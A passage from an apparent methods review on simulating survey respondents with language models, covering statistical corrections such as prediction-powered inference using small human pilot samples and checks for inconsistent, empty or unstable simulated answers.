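| Yes, no | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.103 |
| No, yes | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.103 |
| No, no | 0.30 | 1.32 | 0.397 |

Both questions now have 50% yes answers, and the correlation between them has barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.59. Of all the distributions with the predicted shares, this is the closest to the generated one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is why Huang and colleagues call the step a projection.

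They also prove that the remaining error has two separate parts. Let *T* be the true distribution of complete questionnaires, *Q*ₐ the result with the predicted shares and *Q*ₜ the result with the true shares. Then

KL(*T*, *Q*ₐ) = KL(*T*, *Q*ₜ) + KL(*Q*ₜ, *Q*ₐ).

The first part comes from wrong combinations of answers and the second from wrong shares. The projection can't make the generated questionnaires worse if the predicted shares are exactly right, but it may if they are wrong. The proof assumes that the second model can produce every combination that people give, which a limited number of generated questionnaires can't ensure.

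Huang and colleagues tested the method on 21 questions about personal values from the European Social Survey and 12 from an international survey of teachers. The table shows the results for the values questions when both the questions and the countries were new to the models. One column gives the average error in Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer questions about the same underlying attitude. The other two give Jensen–Shannon divergences.

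| Method | Single questions | Combinations of answers | Error in Cronbach's alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.470 |
| Trained on single questions | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.378 |
| Trained on questions in sequence | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| FullRespondent-LLM | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.078 |

The model trained on single questions predicted the shares as well as the full method, but its simulated respondents were much too inconsistent. Training on questions in sequence made them more consistent but the shares less accurate. The full method had the smallest errors for combinations of answers and for alpha in all 12 tests, which covered two surveys, two models and three kinds of new material. When the full method was trained on 1,000 respondents instead of 28,268, its shares were less accurate, but its combinations of answers were almost as good.

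Most of the improvement came from the second model. On new questions in known countries, its questionnaires had a divergence of 0.028 for combinations before the projection, compared with 0.037 for the model trained on single questions. The projection reduced the second model's divergence to 0.022 and left the error in alpha almost unchanged.

The larger remaining problem is predicting the share of people who give each answer. When Huang and colleagues projected the same questionnaires onto shares taken from the held-out human answers, the divergence for combinations of answers fell from 0.022 to 0.002. The second model had learned from other questions well enough which answers go together, but the first model could not predict the shares accurately enough. A researcher with a new questionnaire doesn't have human shares to use instead.

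## Correcting estimates with a small human sample

A researcher who has no human answers to a new question can put it to a pilot sample, a small group of real respondents. Rectification uses their answers to measure the model's error and correct the simulated estimate for it. Checking that most simulated answers match the real ones isn't enough, because very accurate answers can still lead to badly wrong estimates.

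### Accurate answers and wrong estimates

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, demonstrated the problem for models that label texts, for example as hate speech. They generated artificial data with 90% of the labels correct and used the labels in a regression. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, put the error in the estimate at roughly 30%.

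The same thing can happen with simulated respondents if the errors differ between groups. Suppose that 40% of group A and 60% of an equally large group B support a proposal. A simulation misclassifies 10% of the people in each group, counting supporters as opponents in A and opponents as supporters in B. Simulated support is then 30% in A and 70% in B. The simulation is 90% accurate in both groups and its total of 50% is correct, but the gap between the groups is 40 points instead of 20.

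For a regression with one explanatory variable *Z*, Hullman and colleagues give the error in the slope as

Cov(*Z*, *ε*) / Var(*Z*),

where *ε* is the simulated answer minus the human one. In the example this is 0.05/0.25 = 0.20, the extra 20 points. High accuracy keeps most of the errors at zero, but the remaining ones can still be related to *Z*.

Egami and colleagues also found large errors with real texts. In one set of 500 texts, a language model labeled texts as misinformation or not with 77.6% accuracy, but its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true share in fewer than 1% of trials.

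### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the average human answer. It uses the model only to estimate whether the people in the pilot sample happen to differ from the population. For a mean score, it works as follows:

1. Ask *n* randomly chosen people the question and calculate their average answer, *ȳ*.
2. Have the model answer as each of these people and calculate the average, *f̄*ₙ.
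3. Have the model answer as a much larger number *N* of other people from the same population and calculate the average, *f̄*_N.
4. Combine the three averages: estimate = *ȳ* − *λ* (*f̄*ₙ − *f̄*_N).

The number *λ* sets how much weight the estimate gives to the model's simulated scores. When *λ* is 0, the estimate is the human average, and when it is 1, the estimate is the average of the large simulated sample minus the model's average error on the pilot sample.

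The five-point item about value for money, with a true mean of 3.15 and a simulated mean of 3.25, can serve as an example. Suppose 100 people happen to give an average of 3.05, the simulated answers for the same 100 people average 3.20, and those for 10,000 others average 3.25. The model thus expects slightly lower scores from the pilot sample than from the population, which suggests that the human average is a little too low. With *λ* = 0.67, the estimate is

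3.05 − 0.67 × (3.20 − 3.25) = 3.08.

The correction removes a third of the error here. With another pilot sample, it could move the estimate in the wrong direction, but it reduces the error on average.

A constant bias in the model's scores does not change the estimate, because it shifts both simulated averages by the same amount. The bias can also vary between people, as long as the pilot sample and the large set contain the same mix of people on average.

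### Choosing *λ*

The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would vary between pilot samples, is

Var(*y*)/*n* − 2*λ* Cov(*y*, *f*)/*n* + *λ*² Var(*f*) (1/*n* + 1/*N*).

The value of *λ* that makes it smallest is

*λ* = Cov(*y*, *f*) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*f*)).

With this value, the variance is the human sample's variance multiplied by

1 − *ρ*² × *N*/(*n* + *N*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between people's answers and the simulated answers for the same people.

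In the example, human answers have a standard deviation of 1.19 and simulated ones of 0.62. If the correlation is 0.35, *λ* is 0.35 × (1.19/0.62)/1.01, or about 0.67. The variance factor is 1 − 0.1225 × 10,000/10,100 = 0.879. The effective sample size is therefore 100/0.879 = 114, which means that 114 human answers alone would give the same precision. The 95% confidence interval narrows from 3.05 ± 0.23 to 3.08 ± 0.22.

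The next table shows how the effective sample size of the same 100 people depends on the correlation.

| Correlation between human and simulated answers | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective sample size | 100 | 104 | 114 | 133 | 194 | 505 |

The variance factor doesn't depend on the simulation's mean or spread. A simulation with too high a mean and half the human spread can still improve the estimate if it ranks people fairly well. One that matches the human score distribution perfectly adds nothing if its scores don't correlate with individual people's answers. The adjustments so far aim to improve the distribution, which doesn't necessarily make a simulation more useful for rectification. The answers of Peng and colleagues' digital twins had a correlation of 0.197 with people's, so using them with a sample of 100 people would make the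 estimate about as precise as one from 104 people alone.

The spread of the simulated answers does matter if the researcher always sets *λ* to 1. With the five-point item's narrow simulated distribution, the effective sample size would be 110. If the simulated answers varied as much as the human ones and the correlation stayed at 0.35, it would fall to 76, which is worse than using the 100 people alone.

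Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore have the data determine *λ*, and describe the result as never worse than using human answers alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this promise holds only for large samples. The researcher has to estimate the covariance from the same few people who supply the human average, and a poor estimate adds error. For normally distributed data and an unlimited number of simulated answers, the correlation must exceed

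1/√(*n* − 2)

for the correction to help. This is 0.10 for a pilot sample of 100 people and 0.24 for one of 20. Twins with a correlation of 0.197 would need a pilot sample of at least 28 people before they became any use at all.

Using the same people to choose *λ* and to calculate the estimate also makes the confidence intervals too narrow. The remedy is to split the pilot sample in two, choose *λ* in each half, apply it to the other half and average the two estimates. With 100 people, this raises the required correlation to 0.14, because each *λ* comes from only 50 of them.

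### Whom to question and whom to simulate

The method assumes that the pilot sample and the large simulated set represent the same population, which may not be true of a file of invented personas. If the large set in the example contained too many satisfied young customers, so that its average was 3.45 instead of 3.25, the estimate would rise by 0.67 × 0.20 = 0.13 points. Generating more personas of the same kind would not remove this error, but weighting them to known population figures can reduce it.

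A pilot sample of volunteers or students causes a different problem, because the model's error on them may differ from its error on everyone else. Hullman and colleagues describe an extension that combines rectification with weights for such samples. The result is valid if either the weights or the model of people's answers is right, but the researcher can't be sure that either one is.

The model also has to receive the same kind of prompt for both groups, and it must not have learned from the pilot sample's answers. Choi and colleagues explain what happens otherwise, using their study of COVID-19 claims. A model that has memorised the pilot answers reproduces them perfectly, so its measured error is zero and *λ* is 1. The formula then becomes

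*ȳ* − (*ȳ* − *f̄*_N) = *f̄*_N,

which is the uncorrected simulation. They saw this with a model they had fine-tuned on their 74 pilot respondents. On a four-point scale, it gave the false claims an average accuracy rating of 1.57, when people gave them 2.04. After the supposed correction, the average was 1.58.

### Two related corrections

Egami and colleagues' own method, design-based supervised learning, starts from the predictions and uses interviews to correct them. The researcher chooses whom to interview and so knows each person's probability *π* of selection. A statistical model first learns from the interviewed people to predict an answer, *g*, from the simulated answer and other information. Each person in the data then receives the value

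*ỹ* = *g* + (*R*/*π*) × (*y* − *g*),

where *R* is 1 for people who gave an interview and 0 for everyone else.

Suppose that 100 similar people would all answer 4, that the prediction for each is 3, and that the researcher interviews one of them at random. The other 99 keep the value 3, and the interviewed person gets 3 + (1/0.01) × (4 − 3) = 103. This value is impossible on a five-point scale, but it gives the correct average of 4 over the 100 people. The method gives the right result on average even if the predictions are poor, provided that everyone has a known chance of selection above zero. Because these chances can differ, a researcher can interview a larger share of a small group and still get valid results for the whole population.

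Egami and colleagues tested it by estimating the share of texts in a category, using 100 human labels from sets of about 500 texts. The table shows root mean squared errors in percentage points.

| Task | Correct model labels | Error, model only | Error, 100 human labels | Error, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
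| Power | 60.8% | 26.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

For misinformation, the correction improves precision about as much as adding a third more human labels would. For toxicity, it barely changes the precision, but it keeps the model's 35-point error out of the estimate. The uncorrected model's error was smallest for emotion, but even there its 95% intervals contained the true share only 67% of the time. Researchers would also need the human labels to know that the error was smallest for emotion.

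Better prompts can make such corrections more useful. In a regression on bills from the US Congress, the correction reduced the error by 14% compared with human labels alone, and by 31% when the prompt included five examples.

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) describes a plug-in bias correction for economists who use such models' outputs in their estimates. The researcher uses the pilot sample to estimate how the model's error depends on a person's characteristics or on the question. For example, if simulated scores are 0.4 points too high for people under 50 and 0.2 points too low for everyone else, the researcher subtracts 0.4 from the first group's scores and adds 0.2 to the second's. The corrected scores then replace human ones in the analysis. This works only if the researcher has estimated the errors accurately. If the errors also depend on education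 and the researcher doesn't correct for that, a comparison of people with different levels of education will still be wrong.

Hullman and colleagues also describe a simpler version, which fits a straight line to predict human answers from simulated ones. In the worked example, this line is human score = 0.90 + 0.67 × simulated score, and putting in the large set's average of 3.25 gives 3.08 again. According to Mani and colleagues, prediction-powered inference for a mean is equivalent to estimators that survey statisticians have long relied on to use information about people they did not interview.

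### Gains in practice

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, applied prediction-powered inference to a large study of moral dilemmas. Their analysis combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 predicted ones, as Hullman and colleagues report, and the effective sample size rose to at most 11,275. By the formula for a mean, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human decisions. Even an unlimited number of predictions would have raised the effective sample size only to about 11,400, because beyond a certain point the gain depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

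*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction with much smaller pilot samples. The researchers used three questions that people had already answered: what about 8,500 Americans had eaten the day before, whether 691 Americans were living better than their parents had at the same age, and how well 643 Americans thought Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. For each question, they treated 100 people's answers as the pilot sample and tried to estimate the whole group's average, measured in daily calories for the first question and as a score for the other two.

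Four small language models simulated the answers using four methods. Two methods used personas with either demographic facts alone or a summary of the person's earlier answers. The other two used fine-tuning, either on earlier answers from the same survey or on results from other surveys. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true mean, and the change in effective sample size compared with using the 100 people alone. Its figures are averages across the three questions, and two of them differ slightly from the averages printed in the paper.

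| Simulation | Error, uncorrected | Error, corrected | Effective sample size, *λ* from the data | Effective sample size, *λ* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic persona | 55.6% | 4.3% | +4.5% | −32% |
| Persona with earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | +6.9% | −36% |
| Fine-tuned on the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | +1.7% | −37% |
| Fine-tuned on other surveys | 86.2% | 3.5% | +1.6% | −43% |

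Without correction, the model fine-tuned on other surveys overestimated calorie intake by 181%, which would mean Americans eat almost 5,000 calories a day. For the question about living standards, answers picked at random came closer to the true mean than any uncorrected simulation.

Krsteski and colleagues describe the corrected errors as below 5%, which is true of three of the four averages. The 100 people's answers alone would have produced estimates almost as precise, since adding the simulations was equivalent, on average, to surveying only 2 to 7 more people. The largest gain, 14%, was on the food question, using personas that included people's earlier answers about the same thing. On the Supreme Court question, no method gained more than 3%, and the average *λ* was only 0.05.

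Fixing *λ* at 1 reduced the effective sample size in every case. Krsteski and colleagues treat this version as design-based supervised learning, but it omits the step in which Egami and colleagues use human answers to learn how much to trust the predictions. The poor results are therefore evidence against giving raw simulated answers full weight, but not necessarily against Egami and colleagues' method.

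In the study by Choi and colleagues, the correction again relied mainly on the pilot respondents. Simulations using four kinds of prompt gave the false claims average ratings from 1.77 to 2.06. After correction, all four averages were 2.11 or 2.12, most likely because the 74 pilot respondents' own average was close to this. The true average was 2.04, so the correction made the worst simulation more accurate and the other three less accurate.

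This shows that an unbiased method can make a particular estimate worse. It isn't a reason to have skipped the correction, because a researcher with only the pilot sample could not have known that the three uncorrected averages were closer to the truth. The printed 95% intervals for the corrected averages are misleadingly narrow, with one running from 2.12 to 2.12, because they reflect only the choice of held-out respondents and leave out the much larger uncertainty from having a pilot sample of 74.

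### Fine-tuning or correction

The same human answers cannot be used for both fine-tuning and correction, so the researcher has to divide them. Fine-tuning can raise the correlation, but it leaves fewer people for the human average. Suppose 1,000 people are available and a simulation without fine-tuning has a correlation of 0.35. If all 1,000 are used for the correction and the simulated set is very large, the effective sample size is 1,000/(1 − 0.35²) = 1,140. Using 200 people for fine-tuning leaves 800 for the correction, so the correlation would have to rise to 0.55 to give the same effective sample size. Using 800 for fine-tuning would require a correlation of 0.91.

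Krsteski and colleagues tested several ways of dividing 1,000 answers to the food question between fine-tuning and correction. The average error was lowest when 20% went to fine-tuning. It was about 1.2% when fine-tuning received a fifth of the answers or less, and 3.0% when it received 60% or more. With the larger shares, the simulation added more to the remaining correction sample, but it increased the effective sample size by only about 1.2%. The researchers recommend keeping 60% to 80% of the answers for correction. The exact shares come from one survey and could be different elsewhere, but answers should reduce error more when used for correction, unless fine-tuning improves the predictions dramatically.

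### Would the human sample be enough?

These small gains support an objection that Hullman and colleagues raise themselves. A researcher who has surveyed enough people to measure the model's error reliably might do just as well using those people's answers alone. Kim and Cho's plug-in correction of the Korean simulations, for example, was less accurate than the answers of the 2,598 real respondents alone.

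*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) states that a human response may cost several dollars, while a prediction often costs less than a cent. A correction that reduces the number of respondents needed by even a tenth can therefore pay for itself, particularly in a large study.

If a human answer costs $5 and a simulated one half a cent, the 10,100 simulated answers in the worked example cost about $50 and add the equivalent of 14 people. For the same $50, the researcher could question 10 more people and avoid the complication. Using 2,000 simulated answers in the large set instead of 10,000 would cut the cost to about $10 and lower the effective sample size only from 114 to 113. In the study of moral dilemmas, 110,000 predictions would cost $550 at these prices, while 1,275 additional human answers would cost more than $6,000.

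The objection is therefore strongest for a single small survey, where simulation saves a few dozen dollars but someone has to set it up and check it. The reply is most convincing when respondents are expensive, or when an experiment has many versions and every comparison needs its own large group of people. Hullman and colleagues give health research as an example of a field where precision may be valuable enough to justify the effort. Broska and colleagues show how to calculate the cheapest combination of people and predictions, and *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) extends the approach to dividing a budget in randomised experiments.

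Better models should reduce the number of people needed, but people's own inconsistency limits the reduction. If people's answers to the same question on two occasions have a correlation of 0.6, even a model that knew everyone's stable opinion perfectly could reach a correlation of only √0.6 = 0.77 with a single answer. Combining that model's predictions with answers from 100 people would then give an estimate at most as precise as one from about 250 people alone. Jessica Hullman, in *Validating language models as study participants*, expects a larger reduction when models label texts, because human labellers usually agree with each other more than people agree with their own earlier opinions.

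For most survey questions today, the correction saves a modest amount on a human survey but can't replace it, because each new question requires its own human answers. *Large Language Models* (2024), the first version of the paper by Ludwig and colleagues, says that the only way to deal with a language model's errors is to collect human data and model the errors. It advises economists who can't do this not to use the language model.

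### The simulated answers remain wrong

The correction changes the estimate but not the individual simulated answers. In the worked example, the corrected mean is 3.08, but the simulated answers still average 3.25 and include no 1s or 5s. Subtracting 0.17 from every score would lower their average to 3.08 but would not restore the missing spread.

A researcher who needs the whole score distribution can correct the share of each answer separately, by coding it as 1 for respondents who chose it and 0 for the others. If no simulated respondent chose an answer, both simulated averages are zero and the estimate is the share in the pilot sample. For example, if 15 of the 100 people chose a 5, the estimate is 15%, with a standard error of 3.6 points. The correction fills the empty category using only the human answers, so the 10,000 simulated answers add no precision.

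Results for groups need separate corrections too. Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the simulated answers to the food question by the same amount, to match the corrected average for the population. The error fell for six of the seven groups they examined, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but rose for women (from 4.6% to 7.3%). Measuring the error within each group would avoid this problem, but a pilot sample of 100 would include only about ten members of a group that makes up 10% of the population.

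The simulated answers can also be much less realistic within a group than in the whole sample. In the study by Choi and colleagues, the best fine-tuned model scored 0.85 out of 1 overall for reproducing relationships between answers and people's characteristics, but only 0.40 among conservatives (95% interval 0.00 to 0.65). The correlation between simulated and real individuals was 0.37 overall and 0.17 among conservatives.

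Someone who asks simulated respondents why they gave a low score is therefore working with uncorrected answers. For such follow-up questions, Krsteski and colleagues advise using the available human data to fine-tune the model instead. Fine-tuning may make the individual answers more realistic, but it does not provide the statistical guarantee that the correction did.

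## Tests of simulated answers that need little or no human data

Simulated answers may contradict each other, conflict with common knowledge, or change when only the layout of the questionnaire changes. A reviewer can check for such errors before paying for a pilot sample, using the simulated answers alone or with a few human figures from earlier studies. Failing a test can be reason enough to reject a simulation, but passing doesn't show how close the simulation is to the target distribution, because the tests don't use that distribution.

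### Averages that no population could have

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) developed two such tests in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, one for logical consistency and one for agreement with expectations. They tried the tests on a fact-checking task in which models rated, on a six-point scale, how much harm each of 160 claims could do to particular groups of people. Such ratings help fact-checkers decide which claims to examine first. The models answered many times as a man, a woman and an average person.

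The consistency test relies on the fact that a population's average must lie between the averages of its groups. In Neumann and colleagues' example, group A rates a claim at 2 on average and group B rates it at 4, but the model puts the average for the whole population at 5. If group B makes up a share *q* of the population, then

2 × (1 − *q*) + 4 × *q* = 5,

so *q* = 1.5. Group B would have to be 150% of the population and group A minus 50%. At least one of the three simulated averages must be wrong, although the test can't identify which.

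In the weak version of the test, a claim passes if *q* lies between 0 and 1, and a topic passes if enough of its claims do. Neumann and colleagues tried thresholds from 70% to 100% of claims. To allow for chance, they resampled the simulated answers 10,000 times and failed a model only if almost none of the resamples reached the threshold.

The strong test requires the same *q* for every claim on a topic, since the share of men in a population doesn't depend on the question. Suppose groups A and B average 2 and 4 on one claim, with an overall average of 2.5, and 3 and 5 on another, with an overall average of 4.5. Both claims pass the weak test, but group B would have to be 25% of the population for the first claim and 75% for the second. The strong test tries population mixes from all women to all men in steps of five percentage points. A topic passes if at least one mix could plausibly have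 produced all the simulated averages.

Neumann and colleagues applied both versions of the test to 96 combinations of six models, four divisive topics and four wordings of the prompt for an average person. Twelve combinations (12.5%) passed the weak test at the 80% threshold, and two (2%) passed it at the 90% threshold. Nineteen passed the strong test, which the paper reports as 19.7%.

Oddly, the supposedly harder test had more passes, probably because a mix passes unless the answers clearly rule it out, so noisy answers make passing easier. Titan, an Amazon model, passed on claims about Black Americans with every mix from all women to all men, which is hardly evidence that its answers reflect a definite population. Llama 3 passed on illegal immigration only with mixes of at least 95% men. A reviewer should therefore also require the real mix to be among those that pass. The paper's discussion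 says that 80% of the averages were more extreme than both groups, but 80% is the failure rate of the strong test, which an average can fail while lying between the groups.

Some failures of the weak test are less serious than they look. If a model gives men, women and the average person the same answers apart from random variation, the average person's score falls between the other two only about a third of the time. The model will usually fail, but the underlying error may be the missing gender gap. The prompt can also cause a failure, because an average person's opinion isn't the same as a population's average opinion. If most men and women rate a claim 1 and a few of each rate it 6, a typical person says 1, which is below the average for both men and women.

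Badly wrong answers can pass the test, because an error that affects all three averages alike leaves *q* unchanged. Group averages of 2 and 4 with an overall average of 3 pass, but so do group averages of 3.0 and 3.2 with an overall average of 3.1, although the difference between the groups is only a tenth as large. The test also works only if the model gives the overall average separately, because an average calculated from the personas' own answers always lies between the group averages.

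### Differences that everyone expects

For some questions, a reviewer knows roughly how groups should differ without running a new survey. Men and women should agree about the harm in a claim like "A circle is round", but other surveys have found that they tend to differ on claims about abortion. Neumann and colleagues subtracted the men's simulated average from the women's for both kinds of claim. A model passed if the gap was statistically significant for the abortion claims but not for the obvious ones.

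| Model | Gap on obvious claims | Gap on abortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.45 | 3.42 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0.36 | 2.05 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 0.72 | 2.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.11 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Llama 3 | −0.29 | 0.13 |
| Mistral Large | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.53 (not significant) |
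| Titan | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Human raters | about 0.01 | about 1.77 |

None of the nine models passed on both the obvious claims and abortion. The human gaps in the last row are derived from the paper's comparison with about 1,600 human ratings, and they show that statistical significance is a poor criterion for passing. GPT-5-mini failed on the obvious claims with a gap of 0.11 points, while Llama 3 passed on abortion with a gap of 0.13, about 7% of the human gap. With enough simulated answers, almost any gap becomes significant. It's better to set the required gap size in advance, for example less than 0.2 points on the obvious claims and more than 1 point on abortion. All nine models fail by this rule too.

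The test predicted the kind of error that the human ratings later confirmed. The GPT-3.5 versions, whose simulated answers showed gender gaps on claims about circles, also exaggerated the gaps on entertainment and US politics. The other six models understated the gaps on most of the divisive topics. But this only compares one old model family with the rest, so it's weak evidence that the test would rank today's models correctly.

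Newer models did better on a related test in *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026). The study had 37 models answer questionnaires about work while playing real Lithuanian employees, then changed one fact in each persona and repeated the questionnaires. Changing the persona's gender moved the answers by only 0.06 human standard deviations on average, and the 263 real employees showed no significant gender differences either. Switching between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49, close to the real difference of 0.46. A reviewer can run this test on any persona, but needs some idea of which facts should affect the answers.

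Neumann and colleagues also examined whether human data could fix a simulation that fails. They fine-tuned the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims, or included those ratings as examples in the prompt, and tested it on the other 120 claims. The table shows how many of the checks each method passed.

| Method | Weak consistency | Strong consistency | Expected gaps | Gaps match human ratings |
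| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona prompt, first wording | 44% | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Persona prompt, second wording | 44% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning | 19% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Randomly chosen examples | 56% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Examples similar to the claim | 88% | 0% | 50% | 90% |

Fine-tuning made the gender gaps match expectations but didn't make the answers more consistent. The training data contained average ratings for men, for women and for everyone, and each overall average must have been between the averages for men and women. The model evidently learned the ratings but not this relationship. Each percentage for strong consistency is based on four topics, and each percentage for expected gaps on only two, so small differences in the table mean little.

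Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in an earlier version of *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?*, warn against optimising for the test itself, because the test would then stop being a useful sign of quality. Adjusting the prompt until a simulation passes would be one way of doing this.

### Counting empty categories

A reviewer can also, without any prior expectations, list the options for each question that no simulated respondent chose and those that every simulated respondent chose. Doudkin, of the company Minds AI Labs, did this for questions that let people tick several options. Across 11 combinations of model and question, no simulated respondent chose 66 of the 128 options, in samples of up to 500. With two of five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, though 22.1% of real respondents had. With two of three models, no simulated German named immigration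 as an important issue, though 23% of real people did.

An empty option can also be due to chance. If a share *s* of people would choose it, the probability that *n* independent respondents all leave it out is

(1 − *s*)ⁿ.

*n* should be the number of different personas, not the number of answers. Doudkin's 500 respondents had only 57 to 120 different personas, and the same persona nearly always led to the same answer. With 57 personas, an option that 2.5% of people choose, such as having had a child in the past year, would stay empty 24% of the time. For the emergency room option, the probability is less than one in a million. A reviewer who has no human figures can pick a minimum share that people seem certain to reach for an option, say 5%. With 120 different personas, the probability that such an option stays empty is 0.2%, so the simulation fails if it does.

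Average errors can hide this problem, because leaving out a rare option adds little to the average error. Rules for excluding data can hide it too. In the preregistered study *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), every simulated respondent answered "Never" to a question about cycling. The researchers left this question out of their regression comparison, since an answer that never varies can't be related to anything. The exclusion was statistically necessary, but it removed the simulation's most obvious failure from that part of the results.

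In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models for a company that sells simulated surveys. All nine still left out answers that people gave in the European Social Survey. On one question about immigration, people used all eleven points of the scale, while GPT-5.6 Sol used only scores from 6 to 10.

A model that states a probability for each option can easily fill every category, because any number above zero is enough. Doudkin found no empty options among the 128 in this format. But on the German question, which allowed at most two choices, the percentages from two models added up to 620 and 760, compared with 192 among people. These models' average errors were 10.5 and 20.5 points larger than with ordinary answers, which left many options empty.

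### Repeating the simulation

A simulated result can be a finding about a population only if it does not depend on the wording of the prompt or the day of the simulation. To test this, a reviewer first runs the same simulation twice to measure how much the answers vary by chance, then changes one thing at a time and checks whether the answers shift by more than that. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, for example, found that the average answer to a question differed by 0.05 points between identical runs but by 0.26 points between the Lithuanian and English questionnaires. *QSTN* (2025) presents a tool that automates many such changes, including rewording questions, reversing or relabelling the answer options, and removing "don't know".

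Simulated scores can change a lot when a question is reworded and its scale is reversed. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models rated their support for tweets as an average social media user. The researchers reworded the question and reversed the five-point scale, then converted the new scores back to the original scale. Scores from the two versions differed by 1.05 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for two completely random answers. Because the researchers made both changes at once, it's unclear which mattered more.

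Rewording the prompt can reverse the sign of a difference between groups. In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), one model's simulated gap for France was 0.50 with one framing of the prompt and −0.82 with another. A sensible rule is that a simulated result passes only if the conclusion is the same under every reasonable wording.

*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) proposes a significance test for this problem. A simpler approach treats each wording as one observation. Suppose a company compares two slogans with five wordings, and slogan B leads by 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, 0.4 and 0 points. The average lead is 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.40, so the simulation doesn't show that either slogan is better. If the company had used only the first wording, with 1,000 simulated respondents, it would have been almost certain that B was better.

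People's answers also vary, so a simulation can be too consistent. In one of Chidichimo and colleagues' personality questionnaires, people gave the same answer to a repeated question 73% of the time. Seven of the nine models did so more often, with Gemma at 99%, while Qwen did so only 54% of the time. When the researchers reworded questions about values, people kept their answer about 85% of the time, and eight of the models always did. Reversing the order of the options in a question about interest in politics reduced the share of people choosing one option by 4.4 percentage points. That share fell by 10.6 points for Mistral and hardly changed for three other models.

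The target is therefore the human level of consistency, which a reviewer can often take from earlier studies. Whether a model reaches that level doesn't establish whether its answers are realistic. Qwen agreed with opposite statements 24% of the time, the highest rate of any model and three times the human rate. Yet on another personality questionnaire, its score distributions were the closest to the human ones, though their average total variation distance of 0.38 was still large.

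Tests need to be repeated when the model is updated. In the 2025 version of their paper, Neumann and colleagues gave the same prompts to three releases of GPT-3.5. Between the June and November 2023 releases, the ratings that simulated men gave to claims about Black Americans shifted by 2.05 points on the six-point scale. Such jumps may have become rarer since then, but newer releases are still not necessarily better. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) scored successive releases in ten product lines for their similarity to the Lithuanian employees. The newest release was clearly worse than an earlier one in five lines and clearly better in none.

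Answers can drift even without an announced update. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared two runs from the same day with runs from later days. It studied chatbots' own opinions, but the same procedure can be used for simulated respondents. Ratings differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than within the same day, most likely because the order of the questions had also changed. A test for drift should therefore keep the order fixed.

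### Reproducible and wrong

Even a simulation that passes every stability test may not resemble people. If each run gives the true value plus a constant bias *b* and a random error *e*, the difference between two runs is

(true value + *b* + *e*₁) − (true value + *b* + *e*₂) = *e*₁ − *e*₂.

The bias cancels, so no number of repetitions can reveal it.

Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr measured both properties in one study, summarised in *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on their research network's blog. They ran a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves. ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini produced 21 synthetic datasets, and three samples of people from the online panel Prolific served as the benchmark. Together the datasets contain 11,648 observations of 123 variables.

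| Source of the answers | Consistency between waves |
| --- | --- |
| Simulation, many respondents from one prompt | 0.59 |
| Simulation, respondents one after another | 0.75 |
| Simulation, diverse personas first, then a larger sample | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The most elaborate procedure was almost exactly as reproducible as surveying people. But average agreement with the human samples stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the simulations, and the better procedures improved it much less than they improved consistency. Demographic characteristics and broad preferences were fairly stable, while product perceptions and relationships between variables were less stable. A company that checked only whether results repeated from week to week would have chosen the third procedure and missed the low agreement with the human samples.

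### Checks from psychometrics

Psychologists usually measure an attitude with a set of questions, called a scale, and have standard checks of whether the answers are consistent with one another. A reviewer can apply these checks to simulated answers without surveying anyone, because human results for established scales are already published.

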